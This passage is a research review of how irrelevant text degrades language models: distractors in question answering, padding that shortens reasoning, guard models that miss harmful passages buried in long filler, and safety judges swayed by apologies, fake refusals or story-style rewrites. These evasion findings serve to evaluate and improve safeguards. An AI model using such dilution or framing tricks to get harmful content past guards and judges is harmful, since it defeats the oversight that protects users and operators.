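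Some of the loss may come from distractors that aren't truly irrelevant. A language model checked that each hard negative left the answer unchanged and didn't give it away, but this filter removed only 2.7% of the items. The auditors in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rejected most of the model-written distractors they checked. The two sets of distractors differ, but the 2.7% rate is low enough to raise a slight suspicion that the filter missed some flawed ones.

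### Why hard negatives do more damage

Lee and colleagues sorted question-distractor pairs by similarity in meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning, so the extra reasoning probably comes from examining material that looks useful. In a small arithmetic test, Qwen3-4B gave more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly, but this doesn't show that attention caused the errors.

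Experiments that hold the amount of text roughly fixed support this account. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) always used 50 distractors and varied how many of them a model could easily confuse with the target. Accuracy was 100% with no easily confused distractors, 67% with one and 33% with two. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

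Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced Korean sentence among 100. EXAONE-4.0-32B found it 71.4% of the time when the other sentences were easy, but 14.0% of the time when they included difficult ones. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.0% to 85.7%. They also added irrelevant padding to bring the whole prompt to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Accuracy varied with the kind of padding by at most about 6 points for Gemini 3 Pro, but by 47 points for HyperCLOVA X Think. Similarity between sentences therefore explains much of the task's difficulty, but padding can also lower accuracy in some models.

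Models also filter out text more easily when it is clearly unrelated to the question. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model judged each document before answering. When the unhelpful passages came from other questions, this step raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters. Passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate from the evidence.

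Near misses mislead models much more often when the right passage is absent. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took questions that six open-weight models could answer from memory, such as the minimum wage in California on a given date, and added a true passage about a different date, place or entity. The models switched to that passage's answer 29.3% of the time, but only 0.9% of the time when the right passage was also present. This matters for search assistants because a failed search tends to return near misses without the right passage.

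### What prompting and training achieved

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three of their models. They prompted the models to find and use the relevant material, fine-tuned them on examples with distractors, and trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. Another, which they call Rationale-Aware Reward, also rewarded the model for identifying the helpful information in its input. These are the average scores on the six question-answering datasets with hard negatives:

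| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 19.8 | 45.2 |
| Prompting | 23.0 | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 15.0 | 22.6 | 27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 26.2 | 32.9 | 46.6 |
| With Rationale-Aware Reward | 29.0 | 32.3 | 48.9 |

Prompting had little effect, and fine-tuning badly hurt two of the three models, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. Rationale-Aware Reward raised scores by 4 to 13 points over no remedy. The 8B model gained the most, but most of its gain came from reinforcement learning itself, since it did about as well with answer-only rewards. The untrained Qwen models also scored quite differently in this comparison than in the main results (22.2 against 36.7 for the 4B model), so the ranking of the remedies is more reliable than the exact gains.

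### Padding that shortens a model's reasoning

Hard negatives make models reason for longer, but obviously irrelevant text has the opposite effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before olympiad mathematics problems and GPQA questions. All five models they tested wrote less reasoning than they did without the plays. On the olympiad problems, accuracy fell by between 2.5 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 9.8 points (gpt-oss-120b).

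Padding mainly shortened the reasoning that came after the model had found an answer. With the Shakespeare text, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens, compared with 797 without it, but then did much less checking. To test whether the padding itself caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, cut the last 64 tokens, and had the model replace them with different amounts of padding in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases without padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. The earlier reasoning was identical in both conditions, so this is good evidence that padding makes a model stop sooner. The model also reported more confidence in the same partial solutions when the prompt included padding.

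Shorter reasoning doesn't always mean worse answers. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA questions after one unrelated problem in the same conversation, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. Some of the usual double-checking is apparently unnecessary. In a separate test with repeated attempts at 30 olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

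Restoring the length of the reasoning doesn't fully restore accuracy either. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Olmo model on padded examples until it reasoned for nearly as long with padding as without. The model still lost 2.3 points on a mathematics test when they added the Shakespeare text, compared with 3.1 before the fine-tuning. They also took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had produced with padding and appended an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to only 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, but to 71.8% once they removed the plays.

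Replacing the padding from Shakespeare's plays with olympiad lemmas and proofs barely changed gpt-oss-120b's score, which went from 64.0% to 63.5%. Apparently, sharing a subject with the question is not enough to make a long text more distracting. Hard negatives are probably more distracting because they resemble the particular question, not just its subject.

### Why some studies find almost no loss

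All three of the main studies tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA questions, so their distractors can be compared on the same model and benchmark.

| Added text | Reasoning setting | Score without (%) | Score with (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens of random letter strings | Low | 63.4 | 61.3 | −2.1 |
| Random documents | High | 78.2 | 75.3 | −2.9 |
| Hard negatives | High | 78.2 | 73.2 | −5.0 |
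| One unrelated problem earlier in the chat | Extra high | 78.3 | 72.5 | −5.8 |
| Unrelated chat histories | High | 78.2 | 65.9 | −12.3 |
| 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Extra high | 78.3 | 57.6 | −20.7 |

The largest loss here came from Shakespeare rather than from hard negatives, so the type of distractor can't be the whole explanation. A likelier cause is the loss of reasoning. With the plays in its prompt, the model wrote 66% less reasoning, and its score fell below what it achieved in Zhang and colleagues' experiment at the low setting, where a model already writes little reasoning. Small differences between rows mean little, though, because the studies score answers differently, and Lee and colleagues often gave credit if any of several attempts succeeded.

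Irrelevant text doesn't always cause a large loss at high reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro at high effort with 10,000 tokens of padding. Its reasoning was 20% shorter, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.5's reasoning barely shortened. MMLU-Pro is easier than GPQA for these models, and the padding was less than a sixth as long as the Shakespeare text.

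Strong models therefore typically lose almost no accuracy on average when they answer self-contained questions after a moderate amount of obvious nonsense. Accuracy falls more when the distractor closely resembles the question, especially if the right passage is missing, or when a hard problem needs long reasoning and the padding is very long. Even then, the loss depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% on GPQA both with and without the Shakespeare text.

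Few results exist for the newest models. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on trivia questions that it could answer from memory, after editing a supporting passage to give a false answer. The model adopted the false answer about 8% of the time when the prompt let it rely on its own knowledge, and about 20% of the time when the prompt told it to trust the documents. These passages contradict the right answer, so they are not distractors. True passages about the wrong year or place would presumably mislead GPT-5.6 less often. In *MisleadQA*, such passages misled models less often than false ones, which the models followed 75.4% of the time.

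*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report, measures the effect of distractors on a new base model (one without the later training that makes a chatbot). Adding documents that didn't contain the answer lowered the model's factual scores by 30–40% in relative terms. Part of this drop may come from the test's design, because the prompt began with four worked examples whose documents did contain the answers, and a base model tends to continue patterns in its prompt. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%, a much better result than Lee and colleagues got from fine-tuning finished reasoning models.

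## How much does irrelevant text lower harm detection by guard models?

Guard models are much more likely to miss harmful content when irrelevant text surrounds it. LongGuard (Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found that thirteen guards caught an average of 76% of harmful passages in 256-word texts, but only 25% in 32,768-word texts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), another version of the retrieval study cited earlier, found a much smaller effect, most of which appeared with the first added document. The two studies share some guards, so the difference probably comes from how each test presents the harmful text.

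### How LongGuard hides a passage

Chen and colleagues took short passages with known labels from 17 public safety benchmarks. Each passage is either a user prompt or a chat-model response, which a guard reads together with the prompt it answers. They added filtered Wikipedia text to each passage to reach one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the passage at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

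In a text of *L* words, a passage of *n* words placed at fraction *p* has (*L* − *n*)*p* words of filler before it, rounded down, and the rest after it. For example, the 14-word call to burn down the Harrow Lane plant, placed a quarter of the way through a 1,024-word text, would have 252 words of filler before it and 758 after it. The call would make up 5.5% of the shortest text and 0.04% of the longest.

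Each passage appears once with random Wikipedia text and once with text on a similar topic. This gives 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe texts at each length, or 30,400 in total.

### What the guards missed

The table lists the guards from the smallest loss of unsafe recall to the largest. Safe recall is the share of safe texts that a guard labels safe, so it rises when false alarms fall. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in the strict rows and safe in the loose rows, so the table has 15 rows for 13 models. The last column gives the share of outputs at 32,768 words that had no readable verdict.

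| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words (%) | 4,096 words (%) | 32,768 words (%) | Change (points) | Change in safe recall (points) | Unreadable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | −14.8 | −1.2 | 6.5 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4 | 17.1 | 25.1 | −39.3 | −7.1 | 7.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | −41.5 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | −41.5 | +10.6 | 0.0 |
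| Qwen3Guard-Stream (loose) | 51.5 | 34.4 | 8.1 | −43.4 | +7.7 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | −43.9 | +7.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (loose) | 56.5 | 39.3 | 10.3 | −46.2 | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 | −48.2 | +6.0 | 0.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0 | 70.1 | 32.4 | −50.6 | +5.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | −51.6 | +6.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | −54.4 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
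| NemotronGuard V3 | 78.0 | 36.9 | 16.9 | −61.2 | −32.3 | 36.0 |
| Nemotron Reasoning | 77.2 | 23.5 | 14.5 | −62.7 | +9.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | 84.6 | 68.7 | 18.4 | −66.2 | +16.7 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | −86.3 | −26.8 | 39.7 |

Average unsafe recall over the 15 rows fell by 50.1 points, from 73.1% at 256 words to 23.0% at 32,768. It was 60.8% at 1,024 words, 43.8% at 4,096 and 31.2% at 16,384, so more than half of the loss had already occurred by 4,096 words.

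The effect varies widely among guards. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it gives a verdict, lost only five points up to 16,384 words and another ten at 32,768. WildGuard caught just 2 of the 2,200 unsafe texts at the longest length. Detection did not fall steadily for three of the guards, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic. NemotronGuard V2 rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768, and NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 rose slightly at the longest length.

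Average safe recall, the share of safe texts labelled safe, barely changed. The paper's text reports a fall of 1.3 points, but the values in its table average to a *rise* of 1.3 points. Safe recall fell in four rows of the table and rose by 3 to 17 points in the other eleven. In those eleven, the guards labelled more of both the safe and the harmful texts as safe as the padding grew. For example, the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 21.5% of safe texts at 256 words and 4.8% at 32,768. Part of the drop in recall on harmful texts therefore reflects a general shift towards the "safe" label.

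### Unreadable verdicts

Guard models have to answer in a fixed format, and long inputs sometimes make them break it. Chen and colleagues count a malformed answer as wrong, so it becomes a miss on an unsafe text and a false alarm on a safe one. In practice, a malformed answer is less serious than an ordinary miss, because a platform can detect it and block the text or run the guard again.

The four rows in which safe recall fell are also the four with many unreadable outputs. WildGuard produced 1,509 unreadable outputs at the longest length. Even if all of them came from unsafe texts, the published percentages imply that it caught only 2 of the other 691. It therefore missed almost all unsafe texts even when its outputs were readable.

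By the same calculation, NemotronGuard V3 caught between 24% and 45% of the unsafe texts on which it gave a readable verdict, compared with the 16.9% in the table. For GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B the range is 69% to 78%, so its true loss could be as small as six points. Unsafe recall still fell by an average of 50.0 points in the eleven rows with almost no unreadable outputs, and nearly all of that loss came from harmful texts that the guards labelled safe.

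### Separating dilution from length

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of length alone with the texts described earlier, which repeat the harmful passage until it fills the input. Filling 32,768 words would take about 2,340 copies of the call to burn down the plant.

For this comparison the averages leave out the two loose rows.

| Text | 256 words (%) | 32,768 words (%) | Change (points) |
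|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in Wikipedia text | 76.0 | 25.1 | −50.9 |
| Harmful passage repeated | 85.4 | 67.5 | −17.9 |

If the effects of length and dilution add up, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points. The split is only approximate. Repeating a threat hundreds of times gives a guard many chances to detect it, so the 17.9 points may understate the effect of length when the threat appears only once. On the other hand, such repetitive text is probably unlike the guards' training data, which could lower recall for reasons unrelated to length.

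Some guards may also have received more text than they can process. In English, 32,768 words are usually more than 40,000 tokens, and WildGuard is based on a version of Mistral 7B with a context window of about 32,000 tokens. ShieldGemma labelled every text of 16,384 words or more as safe, probably for a similar reason.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the padded texts by how much of each text was harmful. The guards caught 73.7% of harmful prompts that made up at least half of the text, but 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5%. For harmful responses, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%. These results fit dilution, but they add little to the repeated-passage test, because a passage that makes up a tiny share of a text is nearly always in a long text.

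### Position and type of filler

The position of a harmful passage matters more as the text gets longer. Recall was higher for prompts at the start or end than for those in between, by 6.7 points at 256 words and by 30.9 points at 16,384. For responses, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points, and the start was the best position at every length. Even for prompts at the end, recall dropped from 55.5% to 31.3% when the text doubled from 16,384 to 32,768 words.

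Filler on the same topic as the passage lowered recall slightly less than random filler did. Average recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related text, and only GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B showed the opposite pattern. In question answering, by contrast, text that resembles the question usually lowers accuracy the most. This may be because related text competes with the right answer but doesn't compete with a threat. Chen and colleagues suggest that text on a risky topic primes a guard to flag the passage. If so, it may also prime the guard to flag safe passages, and part of the gain in recall would come from a lower threshold for flagging.

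Because it would be unusual to find a harmful prompt in a Wikipedia article, the researchers also hid 800 passages from the same collection, half of them harmful, in three other kinds of text and ran six of the guard models on the combined texts.

| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words (%) | 2,048 words (%) | 32,768 words (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 68.7 | 44.0 | 27.3 | −41.3 |
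| Source code | 83.7 | 66.0 | 49.0 | −34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 51.0 | 38.7 | −33.0 |

The same six guards lost about 50 points in the main test. Each figure here comes from only about 50 harmful passages, so the ranking of the fillers is uncertain, but the large decline clearly doesn't depend on using English Wikipedia as the filler. Chats gave the lowest recall at all five lengths the paper reports. Perhaps a harmful prompt stands out less among other prompts than among lines of code.

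### Documents added by a search system

She and colleagues studied a more common arrangement, in which a search system attaches documents to a user's query. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and attached the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 judged every query with and without the passages, as did OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, general models that the researchers prompted to act as guards.

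When the models served as input guards, irrelevant text changed their verdicts on 10.9% of queries on average, with rates ranging from 3% to 24% (Llama Guard 4). Every query was harmful, so each changed verdict was either a new miss or a new catch. The share of missed queries rose by 7.3 points on average. Together, these averages imply that the guards newly missed 9.1% of queries and newly caught 1.8%.

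To test output guards, the researchers collected 54,179 responses that eight chat models had written with the documents in their prompts. Each guard judged each response twice, once after the query alone and once after the query with its documents. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. These responses have no correct labels, so the changes could be improvements or mistakes. Some may be reasonable, since a document can be relevant to a response that draws on it.

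A model's stability as an input guard poorly predicted its stability as an output guard. For example, gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable input guard but the least stable output guard.

Documents beyond the first had little effect. Gpt-oss-20B's flip rate as an output guard rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight, and the other output guards' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Among the input guards, Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of documents, Llama Guard 2 was mildly sensitive, and the other three hardly changed.

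The first document may not account for the whole initial jump, because attaching it also wraps the query in a template with headings and an instruction to answer from the documents and the model's own knowledge. The template alone might flip some verdicts. Running it without any documents would show how many.

The topic of the documents had a small and inconsistent effect. Random documents caused fewer flips than related ones in four of the five output guards, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Among input guards, random documents caused fewer flips in Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more in Llama Guard 4 and slightly more in Llama Guard 2. LongGuard's difference, in favour of related filler, was also small.

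Input guards also flipped their labels on safe queries about 14% of the time. The 1,569 queries came from benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions containing a violent-sounding word. Many were probably near the boundary between the two labels, so the labels on ordinary safe queries would presumably flip less often.

She and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither helped much. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 points as an input guard and 1.5 points as an output guard. At the high setting, gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about a fifth of cases. The small benefit of more reasoning fits what Zhang and colleagues found in question answering, where low reasoning effort already removed much of the instability. The other remedy, a prompt telling the guard to ignore retrieved documents,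 modestly reduced flips in three of the five input guards and all five output guards.

### Picking out harmful sentences

A moderator may need to know which sentence is harmful, which is harder than labelling the whole text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave models a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They used small versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which are general chat models rather than guards. The sentences came from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Most lists were between 600 and 6,000 tokens long, and they repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences.

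When the models read one sentence at a time, they flagged too many as harmful. Llama 3 caught 89% of the hateful sentences in one dataset, but it flagged 71% of all the sentences there when only 38% were hateful. When it read the sentences in a list, it flagged a share much closer to the true one but caught fewer of the harmful sentences. The models were apparently better at flagging the right number of sentences than at identifying the harmful ones.

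To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell. Precision fell partly because harmful sentences made up a smaller share of the total. If a model always catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, its precision is 80% when half of the sentences are harmful but only 17% when one in twenty is. Recall doesn't depend on that share, so its decline is better evidence that harmful sentences became harder to find. However, the lists also got longer, which may have contributed to the decline, and this test has no counterpart to LongGuard's repeated passages.

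Another test kept the length fixed and varied the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall and precision rose with the share. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, stopped improving at around 25% and then sometimes declined, because the models wrongly flagged more of the harmless sentences.

Harmful sentences were generally easiest to detect in the first third of a list and hardest in the last third, though Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the datasets. LongGuard also found an advantage for the start, but the guards it tested did well with prompts at the end too. This may be because a guard gives a single verdict after reading everything, while the models given lists had to write the sentence numbers in ascending order and may have stopped before reaching the last ones.

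The models detected explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse, even in single sentences. Given one sentence at a time, Qwen2.5 caught 86.6% of explicitly offensive sentences and 59.1% of implicitly offensive ones. The gap would have to widen as the list of sentences grows to show that surrounding text hides implied abuse more effectively than explicit abuse.

### Why the studies disagree about length

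In LongGuard, Llama Guard 3's unsafe recall fell from 66.1% at 256 words to 37.7% at 1,024 and 25.9% at 4,096. In the other guard study, which used retrieved documents, its verdicts on queries hardly depended on whether it saw one document or ten. The difference between the two studies' results therefore can't be due only to which guards they tested.

Some of the retrieval study's inputs were also long. The study left Llama Guard 2 out of the tests with eight or more documents because most of those inputs exceeded the model's context window, which is 8,000 tokens according to Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) in *AprielGuard*. Eight documents must therefore often have come to around 6,000 words, a length at which Llama Guard 3 misses most harmful passages in LongGuard.

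The studies start from different baselines. The retrieval study compares each padded query with an unpadded one, while LongGuard's shortest texts usually contain filler already. Much of the initial jump from adding any text would therefore occur before LongGuard's first measurement. This helps explain why only the retrieval study shows such a jump, but not why its flip rates stay nearly flat afterward.

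The most likely reason is that a guard in the retrieval study doesn't have to locate the harmful text. The query always comes last, after the word "Question", and the guard's instructions cover only the last user message. In LongGuard, the harmful passage can be anywhere and is unmarked. LongGuard's results support this explanation, since guards caught harmful prompts much more easily at the end of a text than in the middle.

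Position doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because the guards in LongGuard still missed nearly half of the harmful prompts placed at the end of 16,384-word texts. The label before the query may also help explain it, as may the queries themselves, many of which are short and direct. Moving the query to a random place among the documents and removing its label would test this. If flip rates then rose steadily with each document, the two studies would agree.

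Added text affected the gpt-oss family least across the studies. The two gpt-oss models were the most stable input guards when given retrieved documents, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, which OpenAI built from gpt-oss-20B, had the smallest drop in performance in LongGuard.

### A guard trained on long inputs

Some of the loss may occur because developers have trained most guards on short texts. Kasundra and colleagues, at the software company ServiceNow, trained the 8-billion-parameter AprielGuard on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, including incident reports, long conversations and retrieved documents. They had inserted harmful material at various points in about half of the texts. AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones.

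AprielGuard's 96% recall on long texts is far better than most of LongGuard's results at similar lengths, but the test may have been easier. AprielGuard caught only 89% of harmful items on public benchmarks, which consist mostly of short texts. The long texts came from its own developers and may have resembled its training data or contained more obvious harm. The test didn't include short versions of the same items, so it can't show how much the added length lowered recall. When AprielGuard wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, its recall fell from 96% to 78% on the long texts, but by only two points on the public benchmarks.

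## Do irrelevant features of a response change an automated judge's safety verdict?

Adding an apology before a harmful answer can make an automated judge rate the answer as safer. Chat models usually apologise when they refuse, so the apology makes a harmful response resemble a safe one. This is probably the closest safety counterpart to AddSent, the 2017 method that added a sentence resembling the question. Some judges' verdicts barely change, while other judges prefer the apologetic version almost every time.

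### Five artifacts and two tests

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant collected 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about toxicity, misinformation, self-harm, sexual content and child abuse. Eleven judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families chose the safer response in each pair or called a tie. The researchers tested five artifacts:

- *apology*: an apologetic refusal before the response
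- *authority*: a fake source
- *halo*: a closing offer to help with something else
- *verbosity*: a longer rewording with the same meaning
- *position*: the order in which the judge reads the two responses

In their first test, the researchers paired each response with an otherwise identical copy that contained the artifact, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the share that the original wins. If the altered copy wins 60%, loses 10% and ties the rest, the score is +50. In the second, more realistic test, the judge compared responses from two chat models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added the artifact to all of its responses.

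The table gives the effect's range across the eleven judges and its average size, ignoring sign. For position, a positive score means the judge favours the first response.

| Artifact | Same response, range | Average size | Two models, range | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | 55.7 | −8 to +15 | 7.9 |
| Position | −36 to +64 | 11.6 | −29 to +18 | 12.3 |
| Authority | −48 to +2 | 11.3 | −8 to 0 | 3.6 |
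| Verbosity | −25 to +8 | 9.9 | −2 to 0 | 0.7 |
| Halo | −17 to +10 | 5.0 | −1 to +2 | 0.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo's +97 shows how consistently it preferred the apology, but not how strongly, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison when two responses don't otherwise differ. The second test is a better measure of strength. In that test, the apology moved GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts by 15 points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison between two models. Command R was the only judge that clearly preferred responses without the apology (−49 and −8).

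Position had the largest average effect in the second test, but it is also the easiest artifact to correct for, since an evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and average the results. The small effect of verbosity may be partly due to the judges' prompt, which includes a worked example that pairs a response with a longer rewording and gives "Tie" as the answer.

Agreement with human annotators is a poor predictor of robustness. The apology barely changed Command R Plus's verdicts (−2 and +1), yet the model agreed with annotators on only 62% of pairs, the joint lowest figure. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, but scored +66 for the apology in the first test. A judge that declares ties too often would appear robust in the first test and still agree poorly with people, so passing that test is weak evidence of good judgment.

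### Repeated runs and panels of judges

The researchers also repeated the same comparisons at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Mistral 8x7b's votes never changed, while 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's votes and 4.2% of Llama 3 70B's did. These changes mostly cancelled out, and no win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. The shifts caused by the apology are therefore much too large to be random variation.

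Using a panel of judges that decides by majority vote helped, but even the best panel remained sensitive to apologies and position. It combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. For example, Llama 3 70B favours the first response by 18 points and Claude 3 Sonnet favours the second by 16. But both favour the apology, and a majority vote can't cancel a bias that most of the members share. The panel's measured improvement is probably also somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked its members using results from the same tests.

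### Restyling the whole response

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 responses, half of them harmful, in the style of a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator who couldn't see the original labels gave almost exactly the same labels to the new versions. Four safety judges then labelled both the original and rewritten responses. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

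| Judge | Original (%) | Bulleted list (%) | News (%) | Story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The story style raised the HarmBench judge's miss rate by 24 percentage points, or 12 more of the 50 harmful responses. Part of this increase reflects a change in the judge's threshold for calling a response harmful. The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms, and the HarmBench judge's false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. Llama Guard 3 moved the other way, and its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%.

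Rewriting a response is a less reliable test of whether style affects a judge than adding an irrelevant sentence, because rewriting can also remove some of the detail that made the response dangerous. Even if the response is still labeled "harmful", a change in the judge's verdict may be partly due to the lost detail.

### Adding text around an unchanged response

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Style Over Substance* by leaving every response unchanged and adding a fixed text before or after it. They used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, nine added texts and eight judges, one of which was a simple keyword matcher. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the same judge gave different verdicts on identical input.

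Added texts that only set a tone, such as a disclaimer or a remark about ethics, flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. These rates were several times higher than the rate at which either judge's verdicts changed without added text. For the other language-model judges, the figure was 0.6% or less. Texts that also made a claim, such as an apparent refusal, had about three times the effect on GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. The text with the largest effect flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than they did from noise alone.

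Much of the weakness came from the grading prompt. The 19.9% fell to 1.7% when the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter prompt that told it to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content. The original prompt had already told the judge to grade content rather than tone, so a general warning evidently wasn't enough.

Irrelevant text seems to harm judges' performance less when it is outside the response. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges notes explaining unfamiliar terms in a user's request, then shuffled the notes so that they explained the wrong terms. Shuffling them caused no notable drop in performance. Unlike an apology, which makes a response look like a refusal, a note about an unrelated term doesn't make a request look safe.

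### Consistency across criteria and languages

Whether a response is safe is also a vaguer question than whether the model refused. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges about six properties of each response, including safety, refusal, helpfulness and warnings. Of the 356 queries, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The other 56 concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. They translated every response into five languages and made ten restyled versions of each response to the 300 queries.

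GPT-4o-mini gave restyled responses the same safety label 98.9% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.13. A judge that called a random 1% of responses unsafe would agree with itself 98% of the time and have an alpha of about zero. High agreement on mostly safe responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge would recognise the unsafe ones consistently.

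Judges disagreed more with each other. On the English advice responses, their safety labels matched 73.8% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. On violence and crime, alpha was 0.60 for safety and 0.90 for refusal. The safety alpha for that category also varied somewhat with translation, from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French.

Some of the inconsistency may be legitimate, because the restyled versions included stronger and more cautious endorsements, and a cautious answer to a question about credit or hiring may be safer. The study had no human labels to settle this. Its results are still a problem for panels of judges, because a majority vote among members with different ideas of safety doesn't measure any one of those ideas.

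### The same artifacts when judges rate quality or correctness

Judges of answer quality are also biased, sometimes in the opposite direction from safety judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's work, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favour longer answers and fake references. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, safety judges mostly penalised fake sources and showed no preference on length. Penalising fake sources may be reasonable, since they can make misinformation more believable.

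Three studies each test the same irrelevant feature on judgments of both safety and correctness. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added a few sentences about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. When it judged without reasoning first, Qwen3-4B kept its verdict in 93.6% of safety comparisons but only 84.4% of comparisons between answers to reasoning tasks. With reasoning, the figures were 94.0% and 96.6%. Some verdicts changed only because the model sampled its answers with some randomness. Even so, reasoning made verdicts on correctness much more consistent and barely affected those on safety, much as it did little to steady guard models' verdicts on queries with attached documents. A detailed rubric raised safety accuracy on unaltered pairs from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it to 87.7%.

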